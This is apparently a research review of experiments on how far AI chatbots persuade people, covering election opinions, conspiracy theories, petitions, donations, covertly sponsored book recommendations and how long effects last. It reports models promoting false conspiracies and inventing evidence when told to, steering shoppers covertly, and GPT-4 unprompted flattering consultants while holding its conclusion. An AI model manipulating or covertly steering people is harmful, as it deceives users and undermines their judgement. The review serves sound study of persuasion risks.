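Waldron reports that the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect of adverts that researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the AI moved opposition voters by about 10 points. In The Star's *Studies* (2025), Rand says that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, changed how they said they would vote, though he adds that this is not the same as changing an actual vote.

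The American effect may have been smaller because voters already had firm views of two very famous candidates. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* cites earlier research which found that people are easier to persuade about candidates they know less about. This explanation also fits another experiment, in which Lin and colleagues asked people in Massachusetts about a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs and found double-digit effects. But the experiments also differed in country, date and many other ways, so they don't establish why the effects varied.

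If settled views do protect people, how easily an AI could persuade a key individual may depend on the subject. A finance minister with thirty years' experience of tax policy might be harder to persuade about tax than almost any participant in the experiments. But the same minister might have no settled view about an unfamiliar weapon or a new disease, and a crisis could force a decision before the minister had time to form one.

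As in the policy experiments, facts seemed to help, since the AI became far less persuasive when the researchers prevented it from using them. Chen and colleagues object that a ban on facts may make a model's conversation worse in general, so the drop does not prove that facts alone made the AI persuasive. The chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite instructions to be factual.

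### Chatbots and campaign adverts

Chatbots were no more persuasive than videos in the 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, but they were more persuasive than adverts in the 2026 experiments, which involved 19,145 people.

The new models were more capable, but they also behaved differently. In 2025 the researchers used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet and, drawing on training materials for door-to-door canvassers, told them to listen actively, build rapport and use simple language. These chatbots typically wrote fewer than 300 words in a whole conversation. The chatbots in the 2026 paper had no canvassing instructions and typically wrote 614 words in the first experiment and 757 in the second. Since Hackenburg's group found that deep canvassing was one of the weaker strategies, the older chatbots may have been less persuasive because of their instructions.

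Chen and colleagues plausibly attribute the rise to better models, but the model, the instructions and the length of the conversation all differ in their comparison. Running an old model with the new instructions would be a cleaner test.

The evidence comparing chatbots with adverts is also narrower than the size of the experiments suggests. Only the immigration question in the first experiment directly compared people who watched an advert with people who talked to chatbots. A technical fault replaced the minimum-wage advert with a blank page, so the researchers used a figure from their 2025 study, adjusted for differences between the participants. The second experiment, which tested the newest models, had no advert.

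That second experiment did show differences between companies. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of people to its side, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5, 14.7% for Gemini 3 and 11.8% for Grok 4. These figures aren't directly comparable with the smaller ones from Hackenburg and colleagues, because the two teams measured different things. Chen and colleagues counted people who supported a position at all, so someone who went from indifference to mild agreement counted in full. The same person might move by only 15 points on a 100-point scale.

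### Persuading people of conspiracy theories

An AI that persuades with evidence might be better at spreading truth than falsehood, because true positions have more evidence to support them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people. An AI then argued either for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

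In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against one. The difference in size could easily be chance. The ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards, did about as well in both directions. The experiment had no control group because earlier studies had found almost no change among people who talked to an AI about something unrelated.

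Large changes of opinion were more common when the AI argued against a theory than when it argued for one, an advantage for the truth that the averages do not show. When the AI argued against a theory, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for one. Arguing for a theory mostly convinced people that it might have some truth to it, and they were reluctant to repeat it. In the fourth experiment, the share of participants willing to post in support of their theory fell by 24 percentage points after the AI argued against it. When Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 argued for a theory, that share rose by less than 9 points, and the rise could have been due to chance.

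Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments greatly reduced the effect of promoting a theory, to 4.6 points, while arguing against one still lowered belief by 11.0 points. In about 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and often argued against the theory instead. When it did comply, it could still mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which a sentence-by-sentence fact-check might not catch.

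Developers' choices also affect how easily a model can be misused. In the fourth experiment, the researchers told four leading models to promote theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories, so belief fell by 14 points. A company can evidently build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse, which would reduce the risk from users who want to spread falsehoods, but not the risk from a company that wants to mislead people itself.

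### From survey participants to a head of government

These experiments probably overestimate the effect of mass exposure, because researchers pay participants for their attention. It is unclear whether they overestimate or underestimate the risk that AI could persuade a key individual.

These experiments may underestimate how persuasive AI could be to a leader, because participants had no history with the AI and talked to it for only a few minutes. Across the four conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. A leader who had received good advice from one system for months might trust it far more than a survey participant would. But frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, so familiarity could also make a leader more critical.

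After the AI had promoted a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief in the theory then fell by 19 points, to below where it had started. A leader's staff could correct an AI adviser's false claims in the same way if they knew what it had said. But the AI in the experiment had no chance to answer the correction, whereas an AI adviser could respond to the staff's objections. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about capture, in which a decision-maker relies so heavily on one adviser that contrary advice stops working.

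People also differ widely in how far an AI can move them. Costello and colleagues estimated that final belief in a theory differed between people who heard the case for it and people who heard the case against it by 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 points in the most movable quarter. Heads of government and generals are not a random sample from either quarter, and someone who wanted to influence them could look for the most susceptible one.

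Even a precise estimate of how much an AI could shift one leader's opinion would not show whether the leader's decision would change. A general might rate a strike 13 points more justified and still refuse to order it, or might be so close to ordering it that a 2-point shift would be enough. To measure that risk directly, researchers would need real officials, weeks of contact with the AI, advisers who argue back and a decision with serious consequences. Nobody could ethically run that experiment with a real war at stake.

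## Experiments on getting people to act

Someone who changes their mind may go on behaving as before. They can come to agree with a petition and never sign it, because signing takes a few minutes or requires an email address, or because they forget. People can also start to act without changing their minds. A person who has approved of a charity for years may give money only when somebody asks.

Whether AI persuades the public or a leader, a changed opinion does harm only if it changes how people vote or what the leader orders. Experiments that record what people sign, give, buy or repay are therefore a better guide to harm than experiments that record only opinion ratings, although most of the acts they measure require little money or effort.

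### Signing real petitions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments, from 2025 and 2026, on 14,779 British adults. Each participant went through these steps:

1. The participant rated a petition, and the organisation behind it, on a seven-point scale. The causes included nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the welfare of pigs.
2. They chatted with an AI for about seven minutes. The AI had instructions to get them to sign without revealing that aim. In the control group, the chat was about a neutral subject such as recycling.
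3. They said whether they wanted to sign. Those who did could open a web page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates and click to sign the real petition.
4. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant completed every step.

The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the 2025 experiment, or roughly one extra signature for every eight conversations, and by 19.7 points in the 2026 experiment, or roughly one for every five. The 2026 experiment used newer models, but it also used different instructions and a different mix of causes, so the increase does not show that newer models are better at getting people to sign. Both effects were at least comparable to those found in earlier research on face-to-face canvassing and messaging campaigns.

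In the 2025 experiment, people who had talked to the persuasive AI also gave the organisation 8p more, on average, from a bonus of between 50p and £4. They were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave money they had raised with that organisation rather than switch it to another charity. The result was least convincing for the only task that required sustained effort, in which participants could click up to 100 times to raise more money. The AI added only 2.3 clicks, and the effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

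### Why opinions and actions came apart

The 2026 experiment compared eight strategies:

- stirring emotion with vivid images and a sense of injustice
- getting the person to plan when and how they would act
- describing the person as someone who acts on their values
- moving step by step from small verbal commitments to a pledge
- asking the person to imagine regretting that they did nothing
- giving facts about the issue
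- giving facts about what one person's action achieves
- letting the AI choose freely among all of these

All eight strategies worked. Free choice had the largest effect, at 23.7 percentage points, followed by planning at 21.2 and step-by-step commitment at 20.6. Facts about the issue had the smallest, at 16.2 points, although they were the most effective strategy for changing opinions.

To see whether this was part of a pattern, the researchers compared each AI version's effect on support for the petition with its effect on signing. A correlation of 1 would mean that versions that changed opinions more also produced proportionally more signatures, and 0 would mean no such relationship. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in 2025, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in 2026.

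Like the figures on claim density, these correlations compare group averages, so they do not describe individuals. They are also imprecise. By a standard calculation, a correlation of 0.05 across 15 points is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to just over 0.5, and the range for the eight strategies is wider. The strategies also differed little in the signatures they produced, so there was little variation to explain.

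The results on information are stronger evidence that effects on opinions and on actions differ. Groups that said they had learned more also changed their opinions more (a correlation of 0.87 in 2025), but they were no more likely to sign (−0.15). In the same experiment, instructions to present facts about the issue had nearly three times the effect on support that randomly chosen instructions had, but about the same effect on signing (12 versus 13 percentage points). So claim density, which seems to explain much of AI's success in changing opinions, may contribute little to getting people to act.

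The two effects also appeared mostly in different people. Opinions moved mainly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, whereas the rise in signing came mainly from those who had. Supporters had less room to move up the opinion scale, but the researchers found that this did not account for the difference.

The pattern fits a simple model in which people act when their wish to act outweighs the effort, and a conversation strengthens that wish a little. The conversation then changes the behaviour only of people who were already close to acting. Many sympathisers are that close to signing a petition that takes two minutes, while an opponent can come to see the petition much more favourably and still refuse to sign.

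If voting works the same way, a campaign could gain from AI by getting its own supporters to the polls without converting any opponents, and opinion surveys would not show the effect. Getting a powerful person to act might not require changing their mind either. A minister who wants to dismiss a central bank governor but has hesitated for months may be easier to persuade to do it than one who has never considered it.

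### AI against professional fundraisers

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI's advantage over skilled humans in changing opinions extends to getting people to donate money. They hired 18 canvassers from the same fundraising firm as before, AppcoUK, which had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and paid them £140 an hour, plus prizes. They compared the canvassers with Claude Opus 4.6, which they instructed to explain what individual donations achieve. After a text conversation that typically lasted ten minutes, each of 2,888 participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

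Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation from the £1 bonus by 21.3p per person, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p. Most of the 14.7p difference came from larger gifts. The AI persuaded 6 more people in every hundred to give something than the canvassers did, and even if they all gave the full £1, that would account for only 6p of the difference.

The persuadees rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about, by the widest margin on helping them plan how to act. They may have rated it higher on everything just because they felt generally convinced. The researchers tested a slowed-down AI on opinions but not on donations, so it is unclear whether the AI outperformed the canvassers on donations because it could write more.

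This is good evidence that AI can outperform professionals at a task they do for a living, at least in text. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that humans might do better by voice or in person. The money was also a bonus participants had only just received. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, the effect was no longer detectable.

### Steering a purchase

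Persuading shoppers is a different problem, because they have already decided to choose something. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles and told them they would receive it. Software randomly marked one in five of the books as sponsored, so about 20% of people would have picked a sponsored book by chance. Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and the rest talked to one of five leading AI models.

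| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first and described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

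The last column shows how many of the books that participants named as promoted were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

The chat format made little difference unless the model was instructed to persuade. The warning and labels helped people notice the promotion, but the small drop in sponsored choices could have been due to chance. Covert promotion worked less well than open salesmanship, but it still led to nearly twice the rate of sponsored choices seen with the search engine, and fewer than one in six participants reported any bias.

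The models did much of their persuading by making the alternatives to the sponsored books sound worse. They added caveats to other books far more often than to sponsored ones, or described the other books briefly and flatly. Conversations in which the models did this more were more likely to end with the person choosing a sponsored book. The models almost always used superlatives for the sponsored books, so the experiment could not show whether superlatives helped. Because the models chose their own tactics, the link between tactics and choices may not be causal.

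Participants could then swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between groups, which Salvi and colleagues interpret as a sign of real conviction. But the choice mattered little to people: books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, yet most participants preferred a dollar, and in a pilot nearly everyone took $2. When the researchers revealed the promotion, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot.

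A company with a popular shopping assistant can steer millions of choices that customers barely care about. The experiment is less informative about whether a chatbot could talk someone out of a choice they had strong reasons to make.

### Conviction without action

Changes in belief and behavior diverge in other settings too. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The control group read cards that argued for the same side as the AI, which is a tougher comparison than a neutral chat.

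The results depended on the subject. On public policy, the AI changed more beliefs than the cards did and made people more willing to sign a petition, but it did not significantly increase donations. On finance, it changed beliefs and made people more likely to stake a small bonus on their investment plan, but no more likely to ask to meet a professional adviser. On health, it changed some beliefs but did not significantly affect either action measured.

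In the policy conversations, telling the AI to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, did not significantly increase petition signing compared with giving it only a goal to pursue. The instruction raised the share of responses containing these tactics from 8.8% to 30.3%.

People can also find an AI convincing without acting differently. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked participants how they would split a £97 lottery prize with a malaria charity if they won. Those who discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5 planned to give £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after talking to another participant and £30.40 with no advice. Participants rated the AI as much more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers, but the differences in planned donations could be due to chance.

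The model's instructions did not tell it to argue for a side, so the experiment is weak evidence of how persuasive it could be if it tried. When asked directly how to divide the prize, it allocated everything to the charity in all 20 attempts. But in conversation it adapted to the person, and the sums it suggested averaged only £36.70.

### Costlier acts and professional targets

Repaying a debt demands more of people than signing a petition does. Choi, Huang and colleagues studied phone calls from a Chinese online lender to customers who had missed a payment in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (2025). In a randomised experiment, AI callers handled some borrowers until the fifth day, when they had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue balance than human callers had from a comparable group. Humans then took over the AI's cases. The gap shrank to 0.8 percentage points by day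 30 but barely narrowed further over the following 11 months.

The humans called more often, but that was only part of the reason. In the first call that each borrower answered, the AI obtained 21 pp fewer promises to repay, and borrowers were less likely to keep the promises they made to it. The software dates from around 2021, so the result is a poor guide to how a current model would perform. But one explanation that Choi and colleagues offer, that people may feel less obliged to keep their word to a machine, does not depend on the quality of the software. If people do feel this way, AI would be at a disadvantage wherever a decision rests on loyalty or personal obligation, as many political decisions do. The Save the Children experiment could not test this, because the researchers did not tell the people being persuaded whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

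People may be more willing to act when they have asked for advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of a control group who had talked about hobbies. The figure was above 60% even for the highest-stakes advice. But these figures are self-reported, some participants would have done the same thing anyway, and the researchers filtered out harmful advice. The study therefore shows that people are willing to act on help they wanted, which is different from being talked into a mistake.

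An AI can use persuasive tactics on professionals who check its work, even when nobody has told it to. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. When they questioned its recommendation, the model added more figures in support, and when they pressed further, it apologised and flattered them but kept to its conclusion. Walsh doesn't report how often the consultants gave in, and no real money depended on their choice.

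### From small acts to an official's decision

None of these effects can be used to estimate the chance that an AI would get a minister or chief executive to take a harmful step. A rise of 19.7 pp in petition signing depends on how many people were already close to signing, and far fewer are likely to be close to an act that could end their career or start a war. An order to attack may also be impossible to take back, whereas someone who regrets signing a petition can ignore the emails that follow. The petitions came from established charities and campaign groups, so participants had little reason to fear that signing would hurt them.

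The experiments show that brief conversations with current models can get strangers to act, especially when the person is already inclined to act or does not much mind which option they take. This weakens one objection to the key-individual route, that AI can change what people say but not what they do.

Powerful people sometimes choose between options that an AI has described to them. An executive might ask an AI to compare four suppliers of security software, receive a detailed description of one and brief descriptions of the others, and sign a contract with the first without feeling that anyone had argued for it.

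## Follow-up studies: how long changed beliefs last

Researchers usually measure persuasion within minutes of the conversation. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes later follow-ups with the same people as rare. The existing ones suggest that AI's effect on policy opinions shrinks by 40% to 65% in the first month or so, and that little of it remains after ten months. Effects on belief in conspiracy theories seem to last longer.

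A follow-up compares the persuaded group with the control group again, so news that shifts both groups' beliefs equally in the meantime does not distort the result.

### Results from one week to ten months

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) studied Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. GPT-4 Turbo argued against the theory with evidence tailored to each person, while a control group discussed something unrelated.

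Two later studies looked at feelings and moral judgements. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), Democrats talked for five minutes with a chatbot playing a typical Republican, while a control group debated with a chatbot whether cats or dogs are better. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people talked with a chatbot about misdeeds, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to make participants judge some of the misdeeds more harshly or more leniently.

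| Study | What changed | Delay | Immediate effect | Remaining effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Democrats' warmth towards Republicans | 1 week | 9.8 points out of 100 | 1.0 point, or about 21% on a rank-based measure |
| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgements (towards leniency) | 14–16 days | 0.47 points on a nine-point scale | 0.47 points |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Policy opinions | 1 month | About 9 pp | 36–42% of the effect |
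| Chen and colleagues | Support for cheaper tuition for undocumented immigrants | 5 weeks | About 13 pp | About 5 pp |
| Costello and colleagues (2024) | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | About 20% lower | Still present, with no fading reported |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI persuaders | Policy opinions | Median 10 months | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, human persuaders | Policy opinions | Median 10 months | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp (not detectable) |
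| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI fundraiser | Donation from a £1 bonus | 4.5 months | 21.3p | None detectable |

How much of an effect seems to last depends on how researchers measure it. On the tuition question, 38% of the increase in supporters that Chen and colleagues found was left after five weeks. The effect on their main measure, which averaged answers to three questions on five-point scales, fell from 0.363 to 0.206 points, so 57% was left. The figures differ because someone who has only just become a supporter can stop counting as one while still viewing the policy more favorably than they did originally.

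The 21% figure for warmth towards Republicans is also less certain than it looks. Lira Luttges and colleagues' preplanned test found no significant effect after a week. They switched to ranks because so many Democrats rated Republicans near zero that averages were a poor summary. When they added participants from an earlier experiment, they detected a small effect. On either measure, most of the new warmth had gone within a week.

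In Teng and colleagues' study, a chatbot's effect on how leniently people rated misdeeds was the same at the start and end of two weeks, after subtracting the change in the control condition. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing stronger, but ratings in the control condition also drifted downwards over that time. Only 47 people came back, too few to rule out moderate fading, and they rated the same misdeeds again, so some may have remembered their earlier answers. The chatbot's effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers was mostly gone by the follow-up.

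The conspiracy study is the strongest evidence that AI can change beliefs for months. Belief fell by 20%, so someone who rated a theory at 80 out of 100 would rate it at 64 after the conversation. The researchers resurveyed participants in the first of two experiments after ten days and two months. Nieman Lab quotes their conclusion that the effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months".

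*Science*, which published the study, later issued an expression of concern about it. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their rules for screening participants inconsistently and that some of the published numbers were hard to reproduce. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the researchers found the problems themselves and say that a reanalysis upholds their findings. In the corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026, which cover 2,044 believers, belief still fell by about 20%, and the reduction remained two months later. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) also found that such conversations reduce belief, although three of its five researchers had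 worked on the original study.

### Fast loss, then slow

If an effect shrinks by the same proportion every month, the share left after *t* months is *r*^*t*, where *r* is the share left after one month. The one-month figures for policy opinions, 36% and 42%, average 39%. At that rate, 0.9% of the effect would be left after five months (0.39^5) and less than 0.01% after ten (0.39^10). An effect of 12.9 pp would shrink to about 0.001 pp in ten months.

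Hackenburg and colleagues found that 1.9 percentage points of the effect remained, about 14% of the original. The margin of error runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or 3% to 26% of the original, but even 3% is more than 300 times what would remain if the effect had faded at a constant rate. They add that a shift lasting months is hard to explain as inattention or as participants saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

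The effect probably fades quickly at first and then slowly. If 14% of it is permanent and the other 86% shrinks to 29% of its previous size each month, 39% is left after one month (14 + 86 × 0.29), 21% after two, and 14% from about the fifth month onwards.

A curve with no permanent part, such as 0.39 × *t*^−0.445, can pass through the same two points. On this curve the effect keeps shrinking, but ever more slowly. The two curves differ little in the first year, but after four years, the length of an American presidential term, 14% of the effect remains on the curve with a permanent part and 7% on the one without. Nobody has followed participants for long enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

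The calculation also combines two experiments that differ in more than the delay. The one-month figure comes from conversations with GPT-4o about a wide range of issues. The ten-month figure comes from conversations with a mix of mostly newer models about only ten issues, which debaters had picked because they expected to argue them well. The effect remaining after one month may also have been larger with the newer models. Researchers would have to survey the same people several times to measure the curve directly.

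There is little sign that AI persuasion fades at a different rate from human persuasion. Chen and colleagues found that, on the three-question measure, their chatbot kept 57% of its effect and their video of a teacher kept 56%. In the ten-month survey, AI kept 14% of its effect and human persuaders kept 5%, but the human figure could be anything from zero to 26%. AI's lead over the humans fell from 5.6 to 1.5 percentage points.

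### What repeated conversations could add

Many people talk to a chatbot far more often than participants in these experiments did. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites surveys in which around a quarter of American adults and over half of British adults reported using AI daily.

Suppose that someone discusses the same issue with a chatbot once a month, and that the first conversation has an immediate effect of 10 pp. The total after a year depends on how the conversations combine:

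| Assumption | Effect one month after the 1st conversation | Effect one month after the 12th |
|---|---|---|
| Each conversation only restores the effect to 10 pp | 3.9 pp | 3.9 pp |
| Each adds 10 pp, which shrinks to 39% every month | 3.9 pp | 6.4 pp |
| Each adds 10 pp, of which 14% is permanent | 3.9 pp | 20.3 pp |

The first row would apply if later conversations only reminded people of arguments they had already heard. The third would apply only if the chatbot found something equally persuasive to say every time, and that pattern could not continue forever, because the people who are easiest to persuade would change their minds early. All three rows give the same result after one conversation, so follow-ups to a single conversation cannot show which is correct.

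Few experiments have tested repeated conversations, and none is conclusive. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults had four weekly conversations with an AI about climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation, and after each one they reported how far it had changed their opinion. But every participant talked to an AI, so there was no control group. The models also had instructions to point out fallacies in what participants wrote, which is different from arguing for one side.

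In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) did use a control group. They assigned 576 Americans to a text chatbot, to one of four talking avatars, or to a control group that had no conversation. One of the avatars was a beluga whale that described how the Arctic was changing. In a simulated shopping task with four choices, people who talked to an avatar picked the product with less packaging about 0.5 more times on average than the control group did, while the text chatbot made no difference. Two months later, only the beluga group still differed reliably from the control group.

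Participants could have another conversation between the two surveys, but a software fault left too few usable records of it. The researchers therefore could not tell whether the beluga's effect had lasted since the first conversation or whether the extra one had renewed it.

People may also become harder to persuade. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), AI tried to persuade participants on a series of questions. Participants followed deceptive AI less as the experiment went on, but kept following truthful AI at a stable rate. A persuader that lies may therefore lose credibility, at least over a series of different questions.

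Participants in *Tailored to you* felt closer to their chatbot over successive sessions, rated it as more competent and told it more about themselves. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them, but their experiment used a single conversation. Researchers could test this prediction by randomly assigning people to one, four or twelve conversations on the same issue and surveying them all a few months after the last one.

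### Why some changes last longer

Changes in factual beliefs may last longer than changes in policy preferences because a good counter-argument can remove the reason for holding a belief. Someone might think that, because burning jet fuel cannot melt steel, explosives must have brought down the World Trade Center. Learning that steel loses much of its strength well below its melting point answers this argument for as long as they remember it. An opinion on tuition fees, by contrast, depends on how a person weighs fairness, cost and sympathy, and a conversation may only make some of these feel more important for a while.

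That fits the difference between conspiracy theories and policy opinions. But moral judgements also depend on values, and Teng and colleagues found no fading of changed moral judgements over two weeks. The chatbots in the policy experiments also used many facts. A fair test would randomly assign people to factual or policy questions and follow both groups for the same length of time.

Psychologists have also found that attitudes tend to last longer when people have thought hard about the arguments. Two experiments that demanded a lot of thought fit this idea:

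- Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, had an AI question people about the limits of their knowledge and ask them to come up with examples of their own. Among 400 participants, self-rated humility rose by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale compared with a control group, and the difference was the same two weeks later. The margin of error leaves room for a loss of nearly half.
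- Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two chatbots, at an average of about 49 exchanges each. One chatbot favoured strict moral rules and the other favoured the best overall outcome. Two weeks later, the gap between the groups was 59% of its original size for rule-based thinking and 74% for outcome-based thinking. No group went without a chatbot, so these figures compare two persuaders with each other.

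Other results count against depth of thought as the main explanation. Watching a three-minute video takes less effort than a conversation, yet the video's effect lasted as well as the chatbot's. Hackenburg and colleagues thought AI's effects might fade faster than those of human messages, because AI's long, rapid messages might leave people less time to think of objections, but AI's effects did not fade faster.

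Counter-messages could also weaken an effect over time. After the experiment, people go back to the same friends, news and party loyalties that shaped their opinion. How soon they meet a counter-message may depend on the topic. A Democrat who has warmed to Republicans may read something infuriating about them the next morning, while someone who has given up a theory about the moon landings may not hear it mentioned for months. Chen and colleagues ran their immigration follow-up from 22 to 27 January 2025, in the week after Donald Trump returned to office and signed a series of orders on immigration. Both groups lived through the same news, but so many messages about immigration could still have weakened the effect of what a chatbot said about it in December.

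People may lose a new belief because they forget the arguments for it or because they hear better ones from the other side. If they forget, a persuader only has to remind them, but otherwise it has to keep answering opponents' arguments, which is harder on the issues a country argues about most.

The remaining explanation is that people who return differ from those who don't. Of the 5,198 people in the immigration experiment, 3,412 (66%) came back. If the rest had kept none of the effect, the average across everyone would be 3.3 pp instead of 5. Longer studies tend to lose more people. Half the participants in the beluga experiment returned after two months, and Carrillo and colleagues ended up with 770 of the 2,644 people who had registered. People also don't drop out at random. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), an experiment with more than one session, women and Republicans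 were more likely to leave after the first.

Dropout probably didn't bias the ten-month survey much. Hackenburg and colleagues got new answers from 2,782 of about 4,055 persuadees, or 69%. Those who returned had originally changed their views about as much as the full sample, and they were no more likely to return after talking to an AI than after talking to a human. AI's lead over humans also remained after the researchers adjusted for dropout.

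### Renewal, timing and irreversible decisions

Because most of the effect fades, a campaign to change public opinion has to keep talking to people or time its conversations carefully. If the figures for policy opinions applied to an election, a conversation the evening before would shift opinion by 12.9 percentage points, one a month earlier by about 5, and one ten months earlier by 1.9. Campaigns would therefore want to hold their conversations in the final days, when rivals are competing for the same voters' attention.

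The owner of a popular chatbot has less need to time persuasion carefully, since users return on their own. If the chatbot favors one side of an issue, each new question about that issue can renew the effect on the user's opinion at no extra cost. The owner could keep opinions shifted for years this way, but they would probably drift back if the owner corrected the chatbot or people stopped using it.

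A changed belief needs to last much less time to affect a single decision. If an AI adviser convinces a president that a missile strike is necessary and the president orders it an hour later, doubts a week later make no difference. None of these follow-ups measured effects sooner than one week, so they don't show how quickly the effects faded within that week. If the effect on warmth towards Republicans faded evenly over the week, about 80% of it would have remained the next day, but the decline may have been uneven.

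Many important decisions, such as those on treaties and budgets, take months of drafting and votes, so a leader who was briefly convinced has time to hear objections and change course. To influence these decisions, an AI would have to persuade the leader repeatedly. That is easier for an adviser the leader consults every day than for a stranger with one chance to make a case.

Voters make irreversible decisions too. A shift in opinion that lasts only until polling day can put a government in power for five years or take a country out of an alliance. But everyone knows the date of an election in advance, so opponents can prepare to answer a last-minute campaign, whereas a leader may decide at any time and in private.

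The fundraising experiment shows that persuading someone to act can have lasting results even if the persuasion wears off. The AI's effect on giving was no longer detectable at the follow-up, but Save the Children kept the money from the first round.

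## Experiments on everyday chatbot use without a persuasive aim

Most people use chatbots for tasks like finding a recipe, summarizing a text or writing an email, and the chatbot has no instructions to change their minds. It can still affect their opinions through the facts it selects, the words it suggests or its tendency to agree with them. When researchers leave out the instruction to persuade, opinions usually move much less than the 10 to 14 points typical of a persuasive conversation, and sometimes researchers detect no change.

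Whether small shifts add up across users depends on their direction. Suppose that one voter rates a policy at 30 out of 100 and another rates it at 70, and that a chatbot moves each of them by 5 points:

| | First voter | Second voter | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversations | 30 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| The chatbot moves both towards the policy | 35 | 75 | 55 | 40 |
| The chatbot strengthens each voter's own view | 25 | 75 | 50 | 50 |

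Pushing everyone in the same direction changes the average view and can decide a close vote. Strengthening the views people already hold drives them apart but rarely changes who wins, because nobody switches sides. It moves the average only if one side is larger. For example, if 60 of 100 voters start at 70 and the other 40 start at 30, strengthening every voter's view by 5 points raises the average by 1 point.

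### Political leanings in ordinary answers

Different chatbots can push users in the same political direction only if they share a political leaning. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, put 46 questions from a survey of American voters to about 40 models, and every model's answers fell on the Democratic side overall. About half of the positions were more liberal than those of the average strong Democrat, though some models were conservative on particular issues. Mistral Large, for example, took liberal positions on healthcare and immigration but a strongly conservative one on policing.

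The leaning seems to come mainly from the later stage of training, when developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. In three model families, the raw versions were mostly near the political centre, while the finished versions were close to strong Democrats. Developers could presumably shift the leaning in either direction.

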